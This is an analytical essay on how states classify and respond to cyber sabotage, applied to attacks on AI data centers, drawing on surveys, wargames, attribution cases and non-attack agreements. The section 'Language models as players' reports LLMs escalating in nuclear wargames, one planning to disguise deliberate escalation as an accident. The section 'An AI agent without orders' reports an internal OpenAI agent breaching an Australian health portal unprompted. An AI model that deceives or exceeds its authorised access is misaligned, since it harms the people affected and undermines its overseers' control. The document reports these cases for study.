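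Kreps and Schneider (2019) reported that Americans were less willing to retaliate by force after a cyberattack than after attacks by other means. This fits what Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, call the means-based theory, in which the response depends on the weapon used. The effects-based theory, which is closer to how lawyers reason, expects the response to depend on the damage.

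Both theories seem partly right. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) described hypothetical attacks to Americans, varying the details at random. Respondents favored answering a cyberattack in kind, and wanted a harsher response to attacks that caused more damage and deaths. An attack that ruined a training run but hurt nobody would rank low on both damage and deaths.

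Stealing a model's weights would probably provoke even less. In 2020 hackers used an update to SolarWinds' software to break into American government networks. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports survey evidence that Americans were highly skeptical of retaliating. Survey experiments repeatedly find them quick to support retaliation for hypothetical physical attacks. Since this compares a real hack with hypothetical attacks, the means of attack may not explain the whole gap.

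### Future officers and the firebreak

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet read about either a cyberattack or an armed attack in Somalia. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no known sponsor. The cadets could respond with a physical operation, a cyber operation or sanctions, aimed at either a state or the insurgents. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

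After cyberattacks, 40.7% of the cadets escalated, compared with 5.0% after armed attacks. This apparent reversal of the firebreak depends heavily on how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical means, or from a proxy group to the state behind it. In one of the three armed versions, the Iranian army was the attacker, and cadets could not escalate because the strongest response on the list, an armed attack on Iran, only matched the original attack.

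Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the imbalance and argue that real escalation ladders also leave less room near the top. They compared the cadets' answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected by chance. The cadets were still more likely to escalate after the cyberattack once chance is taken into account, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference.

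One-third of the cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, which is a more useful figure for a government with a sabotaged data center. Most cadets therefore observed the firebreak between cyber and physical force, but a sizable minority crossed it. Using cyber means for the initial attack reduced support for the gravest response, a physical attack on a state, by about 8 percentage points.

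Using a proxy protected Iran much more. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% of the cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran, compared with only 7% when the Iranian-sponsored group attacked. Cadets who read the second version preferred to hit the group, although 71% of them thought its ties to Iran were strong. A state that hired criminals to sabotage an AI campus might get similar protection even if everyone suspected its involvement.

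Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and they will be junior officers for years before any of them could advise a president. Sukin and Hedgecock chose Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, partly because a stronger opponent might have made limited responses more likely. Their figures therefore probably overstate support for using force against China or Russia.

### Doubt about the attacker

The cadets knew who had carried out the attack, though not always who was behind it. A government investigating a failed transformer may not even know who carried it out. In their 2023 survey experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin argue that covertness matters more than the weapon or the damage. They divide covertness into how certain the government is about the attacker and how long it takes to identify the attacker.

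Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans to measure how certainty about who was responsible for an attack affects the choice to retaliate. A typical question, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), paired two situations. Intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China was responsible in one and 40% sure that Britain was responsible in the other. The proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom.

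Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, but how much proof people wanted depended on the suspect and on their own political party. Because of existing goodwill, they wanted more proof against allies. This is worrying for AI sabotage, because the obvious suspect would usually be the main rival. An American president might need less evidence to persuade voters that China had wrecked a data center than that a friendly country had.

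### Teams in a crisis

Wargames come closer to how governments decide, since advisers argue and must reach a decision. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations covered games at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players were consistently restrained about using cyber operations, even though the adversaries, the players and the intensity of the crises changed. Schneider told The Record that players respond to a hacked power grid completely differently than to a traditional physical attack.

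Past US governments have mostly treated cyberattacks as crimes or something like natural disasters. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, ran three games to see whether deaths would change that. In the games, American policymakers faced a large, deadly cyberattack at home and could retaliate physically or respond in other ways. Harding and her co-authors concluded that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. If so, a president's choice after a deadly attack on an AI campus could depend a lot on which advisers were present.

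Jensen and Valeriano were more optimistic in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019). They concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations do not push leaders toward military force and can offer an "offramp", a way to respond without going further. The West Point results give this limited support, since only 12% of cadets chose a cyber response to an armed attack. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues, however, that two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and that academic research gives no grounds for confidence that such operations would calm one.

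### Hacking a rival's nuclear command

In the most detailed of these games, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 people played in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. About 71% of the players were American, and many were senior professionals. A neighbor of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In a later, more dangerous scenario, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

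The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. One group had a cyber tool, or exploit, that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. A second was vulnerable to a similar exploit held by the neighbor. A third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. Everything else was the same.

| Teams in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons |
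| --- | --- |
| Had the exploit, not vulnerable | 21% |
| Had the exploit and were vulnerable | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Most vulnerable teams became more cautious, although many strategists had expected them to strike first, before they lost the ability to strike at all. The danger came from teams with an advantage, which paired the exploit with air raids or other attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces. Nuclear use was still rare, occurring in 9% of games in the second scenario and none in the first.

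If the four groups were similar in size, the percentages represent only about nine teams, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be luck. But all of those teams were in groups that had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, each team would have had about an even chance of being in one of those groups, and the chance of all nine being in them would be (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. The exploit therefore probably mattered.

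The teams' reasons for using the exploit are more relevant to AI sabotage than the nuclear strikes are. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert, yet Russia's nuclear decree and the 2018 American review both treat disabling nuclear command as a possible ground for nuclear use. The attackers therefore saw the exploit as a minor escalation when their victims' doctrine could class it as one of the most serious. A government that hacked a commercial data center might make the same mistake on a smaller scale, especially if the site also handled military warning data.

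Some vulnerable teams also protected themselves in dangerous ways. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighboring state attacked the team's command network, even if that state had not used nuclear weapons. The neighbor could not have known that such an attack could start a nuclear war unless the team announced its plan, which it intended to do. Other teams wanted to automate launches.

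The game had no opposing team, so players never faced a response to their moves. The researchers also made the exploit unrealistically powerful to test whether even an extreme cyber weapon would affect decisions. More than 30% of the teams that were not given the exploit still included one in their plans, which suggests that the overconfidence did not come only from the instructions.

### Threats that players forget to make

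Deterrence is hard to study because when a threat succeeds, there is no attack to observe. Booth and Reddie (2026) address this problem in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* with a game called Tantalus. Each player picks an action and then sees any threats from the others. If a threat concerns the planned action, the player may change that action before it takes effect. The researchers can therefore count attacks that would have happened without the threat. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

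When threatened, players were as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned physical attack. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. But players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack, apparently because they thought hacking was inevitable.

Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a tool that works. For AI sites, their result favors specific public warnings over simply listing data centers as critical infrastructure. However, the threats in Tantalus reached the attacker just before the attack and concerned the exact action the attacker was about to take. A government rarely knows that much about a saboteur's plans, and players in a game lose nothing if their threats fail.

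### Language models as players

Since 2024, researchers have also simulated crises using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who used five models to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no triggering event, and the models chose from 27 actions. All of the models escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Because they escalated even without a triggering event, the experiment reveals little about how strongly they respond to a cyberattack.

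Newer models reason at length but don't clearly escalate less. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions came from an updated version of Kahn's escalation ladder, but the models were given only descriptions of them, without rung numbers.

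Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These weapons are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The ladder also had eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or attacks.

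GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. MAIM would create such a deadline, because a state that expects a rival to finish a decisive AI system within weeks has little time to try milder measures first.

Payne's game also included accidents. The computer occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. In some games, a model planned to use its own accident as cover for a further, deliberate escalation.

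The largest test so far produced less dramatic results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with different countries in the leading role. The models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In crises, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

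The models' advice was also unstable. When asked the same question five times with the answers in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included extra sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

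A model's choices are poor evidence of what a government would do, because a model has no cities to lose and no voters to face. Payne takes some comfort from how well the models' behavior fits Schelling's and Kahn's theories, but that fit may only reflect the models' training text, which presumably discusses both. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis.

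The models' tendencies matter more if governments consult the models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but a model could still summarize the intelligence or draft the options. Two officers could ask the same model about the same damaged data center and get different recommendations because they worded the question differently. An officer who described the rival's AI project as a threat to national survival might get more violent advice from some models without realizing that the description was the reason.

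In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China against a human American team. It attacked ports and logistics software, more to gain time than to do permanent damage, while American leaders tried to work out whether Beijing was signaling, preparing for war or starting an attack. Sabotage of a training run would also be meant to gain time, and the attacker would benefit from each day the victim spent deciding how to classify it.

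### Comparison with real attacks

In surveys and wargames, as in history, people respond more mildly to hacking than to bombing. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) describes the optimists' case that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response, despite attacks on power grids and the worldwide damage from NotPetya. Retaliation in kind also has precedent, as Ukraine answered strikes on its data centers with strikes on Russian ones.

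A third of West Point cadets wanted physical force after an imaginary cyberattack that hurt or killed twelve people. Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts are not known to have killed anyone, so the cadets' answers don't necessarily contradict this record. Their answers are a better guide to how states would respond to a deadly attack on the grid, while the historical cases are a better guide to how states would respond to a ruined training run.

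A government's decision can also differ from its members' individual preferences. If five advisers vote and each independently has a one-in-three chance of favoring physical force, the chance that a majority favors it is about 21%. Real advisers influence one another, which could raise or lower that figure. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, one player acting as head of state wanted to use nuclear weapons but reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

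A more serious problem is that researchers leave out the option of intensifying the program that was attacked. Iran and Iraq both did this after attacks on their nuclear plants, but the West Point cadets could not choose it. An experiment that offers only punishments and protests will miss the response most likely to speed up an AI race.

The experiments also measure how participants would respond to an attack much better than how they would classify it. Sukin and Hedgecock found some signs that cadets saw deniable attacks as more legally and ethically legitimate, but they did not ask cadets to choose between terms such as espionage and armed attack. Researchers cannot infer the classification from the response, because a state may use a strong term and respond mildly, as Albania did when it called a cyberattack "aggression" but only broke off diplomatic relations.

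The clearest difference between the language models Payne tested and real governments is that the models never conceded anything, whereas Syria and Iraq did not strike back after losing their reactors. An adviser with the same tendency could persuade a government to abandon the restraint that has kept many past incidents small.

Wargames with expert players also have weaknesses as evidence. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* calls games "a moment in time with a small sample of the population". Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, add that knowledge of cyber weapons is split among separate groups, which makes realistic scenarios hard to write. Surveys have larger samples, but most respondents will never make decisions about retaliation.

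### Testing an attack on an AI campus

The scenarios described here involve power plants, soldiers, ports and nuclear command, not AI data centers, training runs or chip factories. The tabletop exercises Abecassis described did involve AI sabotage, but his account does not isolate what made a victim retaliate.

A survey experiment on AI sabotage could start with an electrical transformer that fails overnight outside an AI campus. Different groups would read that malicious software or a drone caused the failure, and that the victim lost ten weeks of training, a billion dollars' worth of equipment or three lives. The scenarios would also vary how confident the government was about who did it, for example 40%, 70% or 95%, and what the campus worked on, for example a consumer chatbot, hospital records or a model that officials considered decisive for national security.

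The researchers should ask participants to classify the incident before asking how they would respond. Otherwise participants may choose a label to justify their response, as Assad apparently did. The possible responses should include speeding up the AI project and should leave as much room to escalate after a cyberattack as after a drone strike. Ideally, American and Chinese officials would read the same scenario with the countries' roles reversed. If each side called its own losses an armed attack and the other's a hostile act short of war, that would be direct evidence of a dangerous mismatch in how they classify attacks.

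Finding enough officials would be difficult. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to detect a difference between 30% and 40% support for force. But in the MAIM example, the case for covert sabotage changed when the chance of being treated as an armed attacker rose from 5% to 7%. Detecting a difference that small in officials' answers would take about 2,200 people in each group, three times the whole West Point sample. Even then, the survey would measure the share of officials who preferred a label, not the chance that their government would adopt it.

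## How an accident or a spying operation can be mistaken for an attack

In surveys and wargames, researchers tell participants that an attack has happened. A government whose AI training run has just failed doesn't know whether it was attacked. Officials have guessed wrong in similar cases, usually by suspecting an enemy.

### Machines that fail all the time

Large training runs often break down. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and that hardware failures caused 78% of the stoppages. Meta lost less than 10% of its training time because software restarted the run automatically.

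Newer training runs use more chips and stop more often, even though the failure rate per server has fallen. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. With 100,000 GPUs, the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

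Engineers can explain nearly all of these failures. Of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run, memory faults in the GPUs caused 155, and only seven stayed unexplained. The 37 numerical errors look most like sabotage. Some were cases of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting a problem. In one case, 32 neighboring values in a model with two trillion values jumped by more than ten million. Engineers traced the 37 errors to seven faulty machines, but some investigations took days.

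Other developers have the same trouble. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that more than 10% of the Chinese company's training incidents are freezes, slowdowns or odd results whose source is hard to find.

New kinds of chip fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of just over 1,600 newly introduced AI chips. A notable share of these were undefined or unlike the failures of older hardware. The rate per chip is about twelve times Meta's, though the two may count disruptions differently. American export controls push Chinese developers toward newer domestic chips, so China may see more failures that it can't explain, and its government has an obvious suspect in the United States.

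Power equipment can also fail in ways that look like sabotage. In March 2025 a transformer fire at a substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day, and counterterrorism police took over the early inquiries because of the site's importance. In July the operator of Britain's electricity system concluded that moisture in part of the transformer had probably caused the fire. Tests had detected the moisture in 2018, but nobody had fixed the problem. The answer took more than three months, which did no harm because Britain was not in a crisis with another state.

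An innocent fault is more likely to be mistaken for an attack when it coincides with something that looks hostile. In November 2011 an intelligence center in Illinois reported that someone in Russia had hacked a local water utility and burned out a pump. The supposed hacker was a contractor who had logged in five months earlier, while on holiday in Russia, because the utility had asked for help. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion. The contractor said one phone call would have cleared the matter up.

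### Spies who look like saboteurs

A state may discover a real intrusion into its network but be unsure of the purpose. The American political scientist Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that governments often hack one another for defensive reasons, but that the victims are unlikely to believe this when they find out. According to Lawfare's review of the book, a state that wants to be able to attack through a network must break in well beforehand, but a state that wants the best possible defense must also break in, to learn what its enemies are preparing. States therefore enter foreign networks whenever they can, yet treat intrusions into their own as threats.

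In the 2000s the United States hacked a group of Chinese hackers to find out who they were and how they worked, and used what it learned to protect its own networks, Buchanan said in an interview with Sebenius (2017). It also found out whom they planned to target next, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*. If China had discovered the operation, it would have had little reason to think it was defensive. Supporters of MAIM would want agencies to enter rivals' data centers to check whether a dangerous model is in training, and a rival that discovered such an operation would have just as little reason to think it was defensive.

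Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, spent years inside American energy, transport and water networks, and American agencies had to judge whether they were spying or preparing to cause disruption. In a joint advisory of February 2024, published by the Australian Signals Directorate as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves for later disruption, because their behavior and choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. This makes sense because a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort.

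China denied involvement. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. If they were right, China was both preparing for a possible war and warning the United States about one. WilmerHale notes that American agencies were still warning about prepositioning in October 2026.

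American officials classed another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, as espionage. Its hackers broke into telephone companies, where spies can listen to calls. An intrusion into an AI data center is harder to classify than one into a phone company or a water utility, because the data center contains both a model worth stealing and cooling equipment worth disrupting. Investigators might look at which part of the network the intruder reached. An intruder who copies the model's weights is probably a thief, but one who enters the cooling controls may be planning sabotage, since the controls contain little worth stealing and can be used to do real harm. WilmerHale mentions that in October 2026 attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away stock. But a spy may pass through one part of a network only to get to another, so an intruder's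 location does not prove intent.

Some scholars think Buchanan's dilemma is less dangerous than it sounds. One contributor to a roundtable on the book, published by the online security forum ISSF, argues that states limit escalation because both sides tacitly agree to avoid it, and quotes another contributor's remark that "awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it". The United States has not used force over Volt Typhoon, which supports their view so far. But that restraint has held in peacetime, when nobody expected the hackers to act within days.

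A crisis can make even familiar spying look like an attack. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole got lost and flew over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The next day, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

### Shared computers and nuclear forces

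*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a more dangerous misreading, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". The study covers equipment that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share. For example, the satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also help it shoot down conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack those satellites only to get its conventional missiles through. American officials would see their nuclear warning system failing and might conclude that China was about to use nuclear weapons.

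Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian warning radars in May 2024 raised the same fear. An American official worried that Russia would think Ukraine was attacking its nuclear deterrent, and said that the radars had played no part in the war. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia was using them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles, so even two friendly governments disagreed about what the radars were for.

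Attacks on commercial networks can also have effects the attacker may not have intended. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian armed forces used. As a result, about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. Germany did not mistake this for an attack on its power supply, though the wider war made the real target fairly obvious.

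Armed forces now share a lot of computing with civilians. The Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle is worth up to $9 billion and covers work at every level of secrecy. The US Air Force has also been moving the air defense of North America onto a cloud-based command system since 2023. There seems to be no public evidence that American nuclear command depends on a commercial data center, and China and Russia disclose even less. An attacker who wanted to avoid nuclear systems might therefore not know which buildings to leave alone.

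The risk is probably lower for the largest training sites than for ordinary cloud data centers. A building whose chips are all used for one training run has little spare capacity for radar data, while a cloud data center may serve thousands of customers.

### Blaming the wrong government

In the ISSF roundtable, Nina Kollars points out that Buchanan's dilemma is about relations between states. Many hackers don't work for a state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, and the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Within weeks, the FBI identified the culprits as two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli. The United States didn't go ahead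 with the bombing, because Iraq and the UN had made a deal about weapons inspections.

Hackers can also frame another country. Malicious software that partly resembled North Korean code disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, but American prosecutors later blamed Russian military intelligence. A third country that wanted the United States and China to sabotage each other's AI projects could try something similar. This might work, since Americans in survey research wanted less proof before retaliating against a rival than against an ally.

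A private company can accidentally cause damage that looks like an attack. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led to cancelled flights and hospital appointments around the world. Many people assumed it was a cyberattack until the company explained. If an update from an American supplier stopped a Chinese AI data center during a crisis over Taiwan, China would have to decide whether to believe the supplier's claim that it was an accident.

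### An AI agent without orders

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI did not inform the government until September.

The Australian government treated the breach as misconduct by a company, not as a hostile act by the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but said the direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government announced plans to create an AI safety regulator and change criminal law. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

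That classification was easy because OpenAI had confessed. If Australian officials had found the intruder themselves, they would have had to work out whether it was a spy, a criminal or a malfunctioning product. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyber activity, not for novel incidents of this kind.

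Governments may also label an incident before they know what role AI played. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee that an attack on the welfare ministry four days earlier was "AI-enabled". He did not say whether people had used AI as a tool or an agent had acted by itself. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI was involved (Alexander Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026).

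Whether a state is legally responsible for an AI agent's actions depends on who runs the agent. The United States would not be responsible for OpenAI's agent unless the government had directed the company, but it would be responsible for its own agencies even if they exceeded their instructions. If an intelligence service sent an AI agent to spy on a rival's data center and the agent damaged the center instead, the law would treat the damage as the state's act, even though no official had ordered it.

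### One failed run, two verdicts

Bayes' rule shows how much a single failure should change a government's mind. For each possible cause, it multiplies the probability of that cause before the evidence (the prior) by the probability that the cause would produce this evidence. It then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a training run on 100,000 GPUs stops and engineers cannot find out why. Meta found that about 1% of ordinary interruptions stayed unexplained. That is the only measured input in the table, and the others are invented.

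| Cause | Chance of leaving no explanation | Prior, calm | Result, calm | Prior, crisis | Result, crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary failure | 1% | 99.89% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 49% |
| Clumsy spying | 20% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sabotage | 50% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 50% |

For sabotage in calm times, the calculation is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. The same calculation gives 0.0002 for spying and 0.009989 for an ordinary failure. The three add up to 0.010239, so the probability of sabotage is 0.00005 / 0.010239, or about 0.5%. The unexplained failure makes sabotage about fifty times more likely than before, but it is still very unlikely, and a bungled spying operation is four times as likely as sabotage.

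Then a crisis begins, and officials raise their prior probability of sabotage to 2%. The engineers' evidence is the same, but the chance of sabotage is now 50%. With a prior of 5%, it would be 72%. Two governments could read the same log files and reach opposite conclusions because one was already more afraid of an attack.

A prior of 2% is hard to defend, though. A run of this size stops about 80 times a day, so 2% would mean that the rival was sabotaging it more than once a day. Officials might reasonably believe that there is a 50% chance of one act of sabotage this month. Spread over the month's 2,400 or so interruptions, that is a prior of about 0.02% for each one, and the chance that this failure is sabotage, given the evidence, comes to about 1%. It is easy to set the prior too high because a president hears about one failure and not about the other 2,399. Rare kinds of failure deserve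 more suspicion, such as cooling failures, which caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's run.

A government that can wait a week before classifying the failure will have much better evidence than one that must decide on the first night. Meta's 1% is the share of failures that nobody ever explained. The share still unexplained on the first night must be higher, since some investigations take days. If 10% of ordinary failures are still unexplained by morning and the other inputs stay the same, the crisis result falls from 50% to about 9%.

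### Hotlines, notice and joint investigations

A hotline lets a victim ask its main suspect for an explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear communication links for serious cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used one to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

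On March 9, 2022, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Nobody was hurt. The two countries had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn them, and India admitted the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had made it public. Their agreement to announce missile tests covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India refused, held its own inquiry and dismissed three officers. Pakistan did not retaliate, and its patience, rather than any of these measures, kept the accident from escalating.

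Advance notice can fail even when the sender does everything right. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like an American missile launched from a submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorize a nuclear strike. It was a scientific rocket whose launch Norway had announced weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. OpenAI's warning to Australia was also slow to reach the right people. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours after it was sent to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

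For AI, notifying other states would probably be most useful when a defect is found or an agent escapes. A government that learned of a fault in a widely used chip could tell its rivals before they blamed someone for the failures. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that governments explain their plans for escalation. Giving this kind of notice would require much less of them.

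Joint investigations are harder to arrange. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, experts from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden concluded that a North Korean torpedo was responsible. North Korea denied it, and China did not accept the finding. The investigation persuaded governments that were already friendly to South Korea. An AI company would be especially reluctant to admit a rival's investigators, because they would want to see its chips and logs, as a spy would. A joint investigation of a burned-out power transformer would be easier to arrange, since neutral engineers could examine it without learning anything about the company's AI model.

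### Promises to spare a class of target

States can also agree never to attack certain places, so that an attacker who hits one has no excuse. India and Pakistan did this for nuclear facilities in December 1988. In the 1980s Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The agreement bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear facilities or helping anyone else to do so. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. The two governments have exchanged lists of the sites and their locations every January 1 since 1992.

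They have kept the promise through several crises and a limited war in 1999, and they exchanged lists again in January 2026. The hardest test came in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. Rumors spread that India had also hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. We can't tell how much of the restraint came from the agreement, because both countries also had nuclear weapons and good reasons not to spread radiation across their own region.

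After a call with President Trump on March 18, 2025, Putin agreed to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted the idea. The White House announced a pause on attacks against "energy and infrastructure", but the Kremlin's version was "energy infrastructure". Only the American wording would have put data centers off limits.

Within days, a gas metering station near the border in Russia's Kursk region was on fire, and each side accused the other of attacking it. Ukraine counted more than 30 Russian violations, and Russia accused Ukraine of breaking the deal almost daily. In April the Kremlin said the pause had expired, and by autumn Russia was again bombing Ukraine's grid on a large scale.

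The two agreements differed in nearly everything that might help such a promise last. India and Pakistan made theirs in peacetime, defined the sites, listed them and set no end date. Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they made theirs, energy sites were among their most valuable targets, and no independent monitor was checking who had hit what.

### Whether data centers could be spared

Several proposals and one existing agreement come close to a similar promise for data centers. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that, unlike the voluntary UN norm, would bind governments not to launch cyberattacks on technology companies or critical infrastructure. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital version of its emblem to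 mark the computers of hospitals and aid agencies. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers much the same legal immunity as an embassy.

The usual objection to banning attacks on data centers is that they serve both military and civilian users. No army would agree to spare its enemy's targeting software because a bank used the same building. A ban would also encourage governments to move military work into protected buildings, and rivals could detect this only by inspecting what the computers were doing. The Red Cross's digital emblem avoids part of the problem because it marks particular computers instead of whole buildings, but a missile can't hit only the unmarked computers in a building.

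This is a strong objection to a wartime exemption. It is weaker in peacetime, when states are not allowed to bomb even a purely military data center. Dual use also does not always prevent an agreement. India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's enrichment plants, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and Pakistan's plant was at the center of its weapons program.

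A list of protected AI sites could start with large data centers, which satellites can already see, and their dedicated substations. Because the list would not cover spying, investigators would still have to work out what an intruder was doing. They would also still have to establish who had caused a fault. But a government that had signed the list could not later call its sabotage a legitimate warning to a rival, as MAIM would allow. India gave up the option of bombing Pakistan's nuclear program, which it feared, although by 1988 Pakistan was probably close enough to a weapon to make such an attack very risky. A state might be much less willing to make the same promise if it believed its rival's AI was still months from a decisive advantage.
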